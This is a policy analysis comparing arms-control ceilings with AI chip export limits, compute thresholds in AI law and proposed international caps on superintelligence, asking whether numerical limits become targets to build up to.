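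American planners clearly sized the force to the limits. In 2010 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced a plan for up to 420 ICBMs, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers. These add up to 720, which is 20 over the limit and baffled Lewis (2010) in *Is 720 the new 700?*. The final plan, published in 2014, cut the ICBMs to 400 and kept the other numbers the same, which brought the total to exactly 700. The existing force was larger than that, so the ceiling did not cause a build-up.

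The United States deployed fewer warheads than the limit of 1,550, and the number changed with submarine maintenance. In March 2022 its submarines carried about 1,068 warheads on at most 240 missiles, roughly 90 per submarine. Over the next six months the total number of deployed American warheads fell by 95. One submarine going in for repairs could account for most of that drop, so the gap below 1,550 does not necessarily reflect a decision to deploy fewer.

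The limit of 1,550 warheads probably restrained Russia, but its final count of 1,549 was so close to the limit partly because of when the count was taken. Russia was already below 1,550 at the first count in 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. It then rose above 1,550, which was lawful until the limit took effect in 2018, and had 1,643 warheads in September 2014, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2015). In March 2022 it had 1,474, or 76 below the limit.

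Russia stayed well below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had 516 in 2011 and 540 eleven years later, 160 below the limit. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that Russia's modernisation is partly an attempt to keep parity with the United States and maintain its prestige. Yet Russia did not match the number of American missiles and bombers. It had about 2.9 treaty warheads for each one deployed, compared with 2.1 for the United States, so it could have a similar number of warheads without paying for as many missiles. A state that wants parity may build up to a cap only if it measures parity by whatever that cap limits.

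The treaty also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, so Russia was free to build more of them, but it seems not to have done so. Kristensen and colleagues report that American estimates of Russia's stockpile were 2,000 to 4,000 about fifteen years ago and are now 1,000 to 2,000, and that an increase the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not appeared. Russia's new nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, which New START did not count, are better evidence of substitution. Gebara (2026), an American general, listed both in testimony to Congress. But Russia has also described its new weapons as a response to American missile defences, so it might have built them without the treaty.

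### After New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to keep its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, complained that the treaty had put "unilateral constraints" on Washington, TRT World reported. The administration wants any new agreement to include China, which has refused three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller.

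Newspapers reported in February that negotiators had discussed keeping to the limits informally for at least six months. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said on 17 February that he knew of no such informal agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant later wrote, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, that the two countries had no tacit understanding and were not negotiating.

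It is less clear what either side has done. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, but TRT World described reopening the disabled tubes only as an option. On 3 March the air force tested a Minuteman III with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*, but the test did not change the deployed force. On 28 October, Balzer's *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) was still arguing that the administration "would be right to upload warheads", which suggests that no large increase had begun by then.

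Kristensen and colleagues thought in May that Russia still appeared to be below the old limits, though they had little data. Even before the treaty expired, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed under 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year.

In November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

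Nine months without an obvious build-up does not show that the ceilings had stopped mattering. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent using its existing missiles and bombers. It could arm the bombers within hours or days, but loading the submarines could take months, and changing the ICBMs could take several years. Each country also has a reason to wait and see what the other does.

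### Total bans

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Because the ban was total, neither country had a permitted number to build up to. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 of these missiles.

Inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty or the START agreements.

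The ban still left a range threshold of 500 kilometres, and Russia designed missiles close to it. The Iskander's official maximum range was 500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it and in 2019 gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty that year and has since sent the Philippines a launcher that the treaty would have banned. A ban leaves no permitted number of weapons to build up to, but if it defines the banned weapons by a figure such as range, designers can aim just below that figure.

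The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole category of weapons but provided for no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly went on developing them until defectors exposed the programme. A state that has decided to break a ban has no permitted level at which to stop. The contrast with the INF Treaty is probably due more to inspections, and to how easily a laboratory can hide its work, than to the wording of either ban.

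### How close states came

| Limit | Kind of limit | Distance from it | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test yield, 150 kilotons | Unit limit | Largest tests close, many far below | Both sides had uses for larger tests |
| BrahMos, 300 km | Export guideline | 10 km below, as declared | Russia could share the technology |
| South Korean missiles | Unit limit | At each new range limit | It wanted longer ranges |
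| ABM interceptors, United States | Aggregate ceiling | 100 in 1975, none after closure | Too little protection for the cost |
| ABM interceptors, Moscow | Aggregate ceiling | 64 in the 1970s, 100 in the 1990s | It still wanted to defend the capital |
| New START warheads, Russia | Aggregate ceiling | 1 below | It wanted parity in warheads |
| New START deployed missiles and bombers, Russia | Aggregate ceiling | 160 below | More warheads on each missile |
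| New START warheads, United States | Aggregate ceiling | 131 below | Partly submarine maintenance |
| New START total launchers, United States | Aggregate ceiling | At the limit | It cut a larger force to fit |
| INF missiles | Total ban | None by 1991, an alleged breach later | Inspections, then a dispute over range |
| Biological weapons | Total ban | Large secret Soviet programme | No inspections |

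No case near a ceiling clearly shows a state building more because of that ceiling. In most, the state wanted more than the limit allowed or was cutting its forces to comply. The closest to an exception is the Moscow site, which grew to exactly 100 interceptors, but the Soviet Union might have built more without the treaty.

This is a small sample chosen by hand for variety, so the share of rows near a limit cannot be used to estimate how often states use their full allowances. The rows are also not independent, since four come from one treaty and most involve the same two countries. Some distances from the limit are based on ranges that governments declared and had reasons to understate, and the last column is mostly inference. A fair estimate would require a list of numerical arms limits drawn up before anyone checked how close states had come to them.

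## How chip makers and AI developers have responded to numerical thresholds

No treaty caps AI, but governments already use numerical thresholds to decide which AI chips companies may export and which AI models bring legal duties for their developers. Chip makers publish their chips' performance, so their response to the export limits is easy to see, but AI developers disclose much less.

### Two chips made for the rule of 2022

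In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export-control office, required a licence for any chip that met two tests, and said it would presume to refuse most applications. The first test was a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting ordinary memory. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second just reaches the limit:

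300 × 16 = 4,800

Transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by reducing either number below its threshold.

The restrictions threatened about $400 million a quarter in expected Chinese sales for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to Fortune (2023). Nvidia chose to reduce the transfer rate from 600 gigabytes a second in its A100 chip, exactly the limit, to 400 in the new A800. An analyst quoted in The Express Tribune thought the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100". The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach the limit, and Nvidia said in a statement carried by Verdict that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

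Nvidia then made the H800, a version of its faster H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives its transfer rate as 400 gigabytes a second, down from the H100's 900. The H800 was also slower at very high-precision arithmetic, which AI training rarely needs. The H100's processing score is about 16,000, more than three times the limit, and the H800 kept nearly all of the H100's processing speed for AI.

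Both chips had transfer rates a third below the limit, so Nvidia could have designed them closer to it. The limit applied to the combined rate of all a chip's connections, not just the fast links between AI chips, which may explain part of the margin.

Chinese engineers then worked around the slower links. DeepSeek fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network connections, avoided a way of dividing the training work that needs especially heavy traffic between chips, and scheduled calculations to run while data was moving. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later export chip, the H20. The limit made training harder to organise, but no rule stopped buyers from making up for it with better engineering.

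### Chips just under the limits of 2023

H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (October 2023) announced the end of the transfer test. A chip now needed a licence if its processing score was 4,800 or more, however slowly it exchanged data. It also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and its *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more.

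The density test was meant to stop manufacturers from dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres scores 16,000. Four chips a quarter of its size would score 4,000 each, below the main limit, but each would have a density of 20 and still need a licence. In the full rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that it had learned of chips outside the first rule that were nearly as good for training AI as those the rule covered. It also let exporters send a second band of weaker data-centre chips to China if they notified the government first and officials did not object. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

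Nvidia redesigned its products again. It planned the H20, L20 and L2 for data centres, which the research firm SemiAnalysis described as "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". It also made the RTX 4090D for gamers. The ordinary RTX 4090 exceeded the limit by about 10 per cent, while the 4090D scored 4,707, just under it, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. Jon Peddie Research reports that the 4090D has 14,592 processing cores, roughly a tenth fewer than the original. Its successor, the RTX 5090D, reportedly scored 4,750.

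The table's scores for the two original gaming cards are calculated from these figures and from the cut in AI performance reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*.

| Chip for China | Measure | Limit | Original chip | Chip for China | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Transfer rate (GB/s) | 600 | 600 (A100) | 400 | 33% |
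| H800 | Transfer rate (GB/s) | 600 | 900 (H100) | 400 | 33% |
| RTX 4090D | Processing score | 4,800 | About 5,280 (RTX 4090) | 4,707 | 2% |
| RTX 5090D | Processing score | 4,800 | About 6,700 (RTX 5090) | 4,750 | 1% |

The gaming cards came as close to their limit as treaty cruisers did to 10,000 tons. But all four were slower versions of chips that Nvidia already sold or was launching elsewhere. Although the rules led Nvidia to produce new models, without the rules it could have sold China the faster originals. The limits therefore constrained Nvidia and did not act as build-up targets.

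The limit also became more restrictive over time. By this measure, the RTX 4090D was about 11 per cent slower than the RTX 4090, and the RTX 5090D was about 29 per cent slower than the RTX 5090. Nvidia could still improve features the rule did not limit, and it gave the 5090D 32 gigabytes of faster memory, up from 24. This is substitution, but the export rule was probably not the reason for the improvement, because the ordinary RTX 5090 got nearly identical memory specifications.

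All four chips come from one company, which, unlike a state buying weapons, earns money by going right up to a limit.

### The export rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed some sales from August, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed that month to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal for export licences.

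In January 2026 the government relaxed its export rules for much faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still required exporters to get a licence, but it allowed case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, so officials evidently chose limits that included products already on the market.

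Several conditions made it harder to design a chip around these limits. The chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, the exporter had to explain any change in its specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. Shipments of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, so a chip made only for China could not be shipped there at all. The earlier rules had limited each chip but not the number sold, much as the Washington treaty limited each cruiser but not the size of the cruiser fleet.

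Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive said that the company had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. China had been restricting imports to encourage the use of its own chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). China had not imported all the chips that the United States allowed.

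The day before Nvidia's announcement, the bureau released a rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been able to rent chips abroad without importing them. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to a combined processing score above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company could not stay under the limit by spreading connected chips across several buildings. It could still rent fewer than 750 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but would find it hard to train one large model on them.

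### Compute thresholds for models

Lawmakers have mostly drawn lines for AI models by *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of speed, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does. A common estimate for a language model multiplies its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need:

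6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold slightly above this, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The 750 H100s permitted under the remote-access rule would take just over a year to do that much training if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP in laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting requirement at the same figure. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary.

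None of these laws forbids developers to cross the threshold, so it should affect them differently from a treaty ceiling. Suppose complying with the duties above the threshold costs $10 million. A developer planning to use 20 per cent more compute than the threshold might expect the extra compute to earn only $4 million, and would stop just below it. A developer planning to use ten times the threshold might expect to earn $500 million more, and would cross it. If developers respond this way, models should cluster just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it. Developers that need less compute would have no reason to use more, because even reaching the threshold would not ensure parity with rivals that can lawfully cross it.

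No well-known study has tested whether models really cluster below these thresholds, but that does not show that developers ignore them. A test would be hard because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out, most well-known commercial developers do not say how much compute they use. The paper collects outside estimates of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.5, both clearly above the European threshold. Such estimates are too rough to tell a model 5 per cent below the threshold from one 5 per cent above it.

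Projections of how many models will cross the thresholds could serve as a baseline. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extends past growth and predicts 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the 24 in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The European duties did not begin to apply until August 2025, so that count mostly shows what developers did before the duties took effect. The median projection rises to 77 models by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For 10²⁶ FLOP, it rises from 24 to 81 between the same dates. If far fewer models crossed the thresholds than projected, avoidance would be one possible explanation.

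Developers may also use less training compute because they have found a better use for their computers. Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. According to Epoch, OpenAI was getting better results from extra reasoning training, done after a model's main training, and did not have time to scale up that method on a model as large as GPT-4.5 before it wanted to release GPT-5. Neither reason had to do with the law, but on a chart of training compute the change could look like an attempt to stay under a threshold.

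### Routes around a limit on training compute

A limit on training compute does not fix what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. Suppose these improvements in algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. After three years, a run still limited to 10²⁵ FLOP would do what a run 27 times as large would do today:

10²⁵ × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

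It would match a model that today would be well above the 10²⁶ line.

The real rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). An earlier estimate for image classifiers was 9 months (interval 4 to 25 months). The next table converts these rates into yearly gains and shows the compute needed today to match a 10²⁵ run made three years from now.

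| Estimate | Gain per year | Equivalent compute today (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, slow end | 1.8 times | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Image classification, central | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Language models, central | 2.7 times | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Illustration above | 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Language models, fast end | 6.3 times | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

Compounded over three years, the slowest and fastest rates for language models give results that differ by a factor of about 45, so nobody can say with much precision how quickly a fixed threshold loses its effect.

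Algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the 2024 estimate, equivalent to a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, with its own finding that the gain for very small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. At the scale of 2023, it attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to developers replacing an older network design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. If progress comes mainly from such rare changes, the average of the past decade is a poor guide to the next three years. If new methods show their full benefit only in larger runs, a developer held at 10²⁵ FLOP would also gain less from them than one allowed larger runs.

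A fixed limit could still leave a developer far behind its competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer starting at a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would reach 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three years, 125 times the compute of a competitor that used the same algorithms but stayed at the limit.

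Developers can also use more computing after training, by having a model write out long chains of reasoning or try a problem many times. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer. Working through 50,000 tokens of reasoning first would raise that about a hundredfold, to 10¹⁶. A threshold that counts only training compute would not cover this extra computing. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore proposes limiting both training and the running of a model, the latter to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is still about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed.

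In *distillation*, developers train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. The larger model may have exceeded the threshold, in which case its developer would have to meet the legal duties for that model. Whether the smaller model also exceeds it depends on how much of the compute that went into producing its training data the law counts toward its total.

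## What the cases imply for proposed caps on AI

Current laws that set compute thresholds let developers exceed them if they accept extra duties, but several proposals would forbid exceeding a limit at all. Some would cap the finished system's capabilities, others the compute used to train it or the speed of development. How closely each proposal resembles the naval and missile ceilings depends partly on which of these it caps.

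### What the proposals would limit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), names signatories as different as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

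The statement proposes a *capability cap*, a rule that forbids systems above a stated level of ability, but its supporters describe that level in different ways. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the statement's preamble, which refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Developers might need years to get from the first level to the second. The press release favors AI tools below the cap for health, energy and education, and presents them as an alternative to slowing AI development.

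A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, would limit training compute instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
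| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a stand-in. The ban starts slightly below the scale of strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They expect models below that line to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they want some margin for better algorithms later. The lower line is about what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a week, which is more than a hobbyist would use by accident. They describe all these numbers as guesses that need further study.

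The draft also restricts research on better training methods and requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. It is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, because AI that can do this might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke assumes a similar compute limit and asks when governments should loosen it. He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

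Other calls are for slower development or a pause, and set no ceiling. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A limit on pace gives developers no number to build up to, but it is hard to write into a treaty because governments would have to define the speed they were limiting.

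### Why a ban on superintelligence alone might draw developers to the line

If the United States and China banned only superintelligence, a company could lawfully train a system just short of it. By naming one level as too dangerous, the governments would also suggest that lower levels were acceptable, and a company or ministry could use that to justify a programme that went right up to the limit. The US Navy's General Board used the Washington limits this way when it asked Congress for ships.

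The wish for parity would add to this. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers stopped at the cap and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the Chinese would catch up about seven months later. Without a cap, the Americans would have kept advancing and been harder to catch.

The most important reason to approach the line is that the ban might end. The October statement makes its ban temporary, and a treaty can also collapse. Suppose one developer has reached the line and is three months from building superintelligence, while another has stayed two years from building it. If the ban ends for both at once, the first will have superintelligence 21 months before the second. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring overwhelming military power would find that lead hard to give up.

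Finke identifies a related problem with fixed time limits. Developers who were sure an agreement would lapse could spend its last years preparing for a larger effort, so the limit might have to cover those preparations too. Japan likewise began designing much larger battleships before the naval treaties ended.

It also matters whether a cap is set above or below what already exists. The 1922 limit on cruisers was just above the largest ones afloat, while the limits on capital ships forced the powers to scrap some. A ban on superintelligence resembles the cruiser limit because it would be above any system that developers have released. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is more like the capital-ship limits, since 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

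### Replies to the argument

A ban could hardly start a race among AI developers, because they are already racing. Many AI companies say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, and Finke describes companies that wish to slow down, or claim to, but fear that others would overtake them. The compute used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year without any ceiling to aim at. Without a ban, the leading companies would probably reach its threshold anyway and then pass it.

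This reply is convincing for those companies but less so for developers further behind. A government that would never have paid to catch up with an advancing American leader might pay to catch up with one that had stopped. A ban could also reduce investment near the line by removing the reward that justifies some of it. Whether the ban drew in more effort than it discouraged would depend on how much systems below the line could earn and how long investors expected the ban to last.

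A second reply is that a ceiling can hold even when everyone has reached it. The Soviet Union stopped at the 950 submarine launchers that SALT I allowed, and Japan stopped at its limit of twelve heavy cruisers. If several AI companies all stopped just below superintelligence, the ban would have worked, even if they had all rushed to that point.

The Soviet navy could tell exactly when it had 950 submarine missile launchers, and the United States could check by satellite. If AI developers build up to the limit set by a ban, the ban is only as effective as everyone's ability to tell where that limit is. With many developers close to the limit, there would also be little time to respond if one of them crossed it.

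A limit well below the dangerous level avoids most of this difficulty. If models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP are safe, it does no great harm if every company and country trains one. This is the best reply because it holds whether or not developers treat the limit as a target. But a limit this low also requires developers to give up the most. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models but forbids new general-purpose ones of the same size, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

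### Where the comparison with ships and missiles breaks down

A government could count missile silos and, in principle, weigh a ship. Naval designers sometimes misjudged a ship's weight, but they knew roughly what they were building. AI developers know much less about what a system will be able to do until they have trained it. Inspectors enforcing a capability cap would therefore be testing a system that already existed, and would find a breach only after it had happened.

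The test result might not last either. Scher and colleagues note that new ways of prompting an old model could make it perform much better without further training. Ships also gained weight after completion, as HMS Kent did when Britain thickened her armour, but that required work in a dockyard.

A compute limit is easier to check, because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. The closest arms-control parallel is the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, which also restricted an activity rather than stockpiles. American analysts misjudged Soviet yields from seismic readings, and inspectors could also misjudge AI systems from operation counts, because a count becomes a poorer guide to a system's ability each time the algorithms improve.

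Inspectors would also have to find the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two servers, which a satellite could not spot as it could a missile silo. But a group that small would need about 100 weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft focuses on larger groups. Inspectors would look for those through sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and informers.

Small breaches of a cap on AI would matter much more than small breaches of the naval limits did. A cruiser slightly over the 10,000-ton limit was only slightly more useful, so the excess had little consequence. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI system, so a cap set in the wrong place could allow a dangerous system just below it. One serious breach might also defeat the agreement's purpose, whereas one extra missile hardly changed the balance between two countries with thousands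 of warheads.

In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the more a state would gain from successful cheating, the better the monitoring must be. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would see an enormous gain, so almost any monitoring would be inadequate. If it instead expected superintelligence to kill everyone, it would see no gain from cheating. Scher and colleagues hold this second view and call the incentive to cheat "illusory". Agreement on a cap may therefore depend less on inspection technology than on whether both governments come to share that fear. If only one does, it will think the other is likely to cheat.

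Companies are doing most of the AI building, which changes the incentives. Warships cost a government money, but an AI system just below the limit may earn its developer a great deal. Companies would therefore tend to build up to the limit when it is profitable, even if they had no interest in matching their rivals, much as Nvidia sold chips just under the American export limits. Governments have more power over companies than over each other, since they can inspect, fine or close companies. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to its chemical firms through a 1998 law.

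Stored research might allow a much faster *breakout*, meaning an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. A navy that had kept a battleship design ready still needed a shipyard and several years. An AI developer might already have the chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run a hundred times the draft's limit would take them about a month:

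10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Governments could also scrap a battleship, but they cannot recall a model once its developer has released the files to the public. That is why the draft has a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models, though this limit cannot stop people from running the models as they are.

### How the proposals use the history

Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties throughout their draft, usually to show that governments have accepted similar terms before. They cite the Washington treaty's capital-ship limits and the 1991 START treaty as precedents for ceilings set below existing levels, and the nuclear test limit as a precedent for a numerical cap. They add that a precedent shows such terms are politically possible but not that they will work.

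The capital-ship example offers only limited support for proposed caps on AI, because Britain and the United States were already cutting back before the Washington conference. A cap on training compute might look equally successful if it came when companies were already losing interest in larger training runs.

Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that none of the treaties set conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set rules for withdrawal by a single state. He wants a withdrawal clause only because a country outside the agreement might catch up. Otherwise he would leave it out, partly because of the Washington treaty's "relative success".

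That treaty is a mixed precedent for his purpose. All five parties stayed in for the minimum term, but Japan's notice ended the treaty on the earliest date its terms allowed. Preventing early withdrawal seems to have kept the limits in force for that term without persuading Japan to want them afterwards.

If Costlow is right that arms control mostly confirms decisions governments have already made, there is little hope for a strict AI cap, because governments would sign one only after they had lost interest in going further. But Japan accepted limits its navy wanted to exceed, partly because Katō Tomosaburō expected Japan to lose an unrestricted race. A government that expected to lose the race to superintelligence, or expected nobody to survive it, might accept an AI cap for similar reasons.

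### Setting the limit low enough

The distance between a compute limit and the dangerous level will shrink as algorithms improve. The time it lasts is

years = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly gain)

where the margin is how many times more compute a dangerous system would need today than the limit allows. The next table uses the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, along with the slow and fast ends of the estimate for language models.

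| Margin at the start | Gain of 1.8 times a year | Gain of 3 times a year | Gain of 6.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.8 years |

Multiplying the margin by ten adds only about two years at the middle rate. Even a very large margin would run out before the end of most of the pauses that Scher and colleagues have in mind, which they think might have to last decades. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years' progress at once. A low limit therefore gives more time, but it cannot replace restrictions on research.

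### Limiting totals and substitutes

A cap on the compute used in each training run would not limit total training compute, just as the 1922 limit on the size of each cruiser did not limit total cruiser tonnage. The 100,000 H100s in the example above could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, or about 1,250 runs a year. Developers could use those runs to test methods quickly or to train many specialised models that work together.

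The draft deals with this mainly by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to agree in writing before any run above 10²² FLOP begins. They could therefore refuse the thousandth run even if it was no larger than the first. This gives the inspectors wide discretion but also a lot of work. A yearly allowance of compute for each country would be simpler to administer, but it would also give each country a target to build up to, as the London totals did. Governments with too few chips to use their full allowance might demand more.

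The total a treaty allows also affects how quickly a country could break out of it. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets existing chips keep running under supervision, to preserve the benefits of current AI. They acknowledge that a state could use these chips to break out quickly, and that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them.

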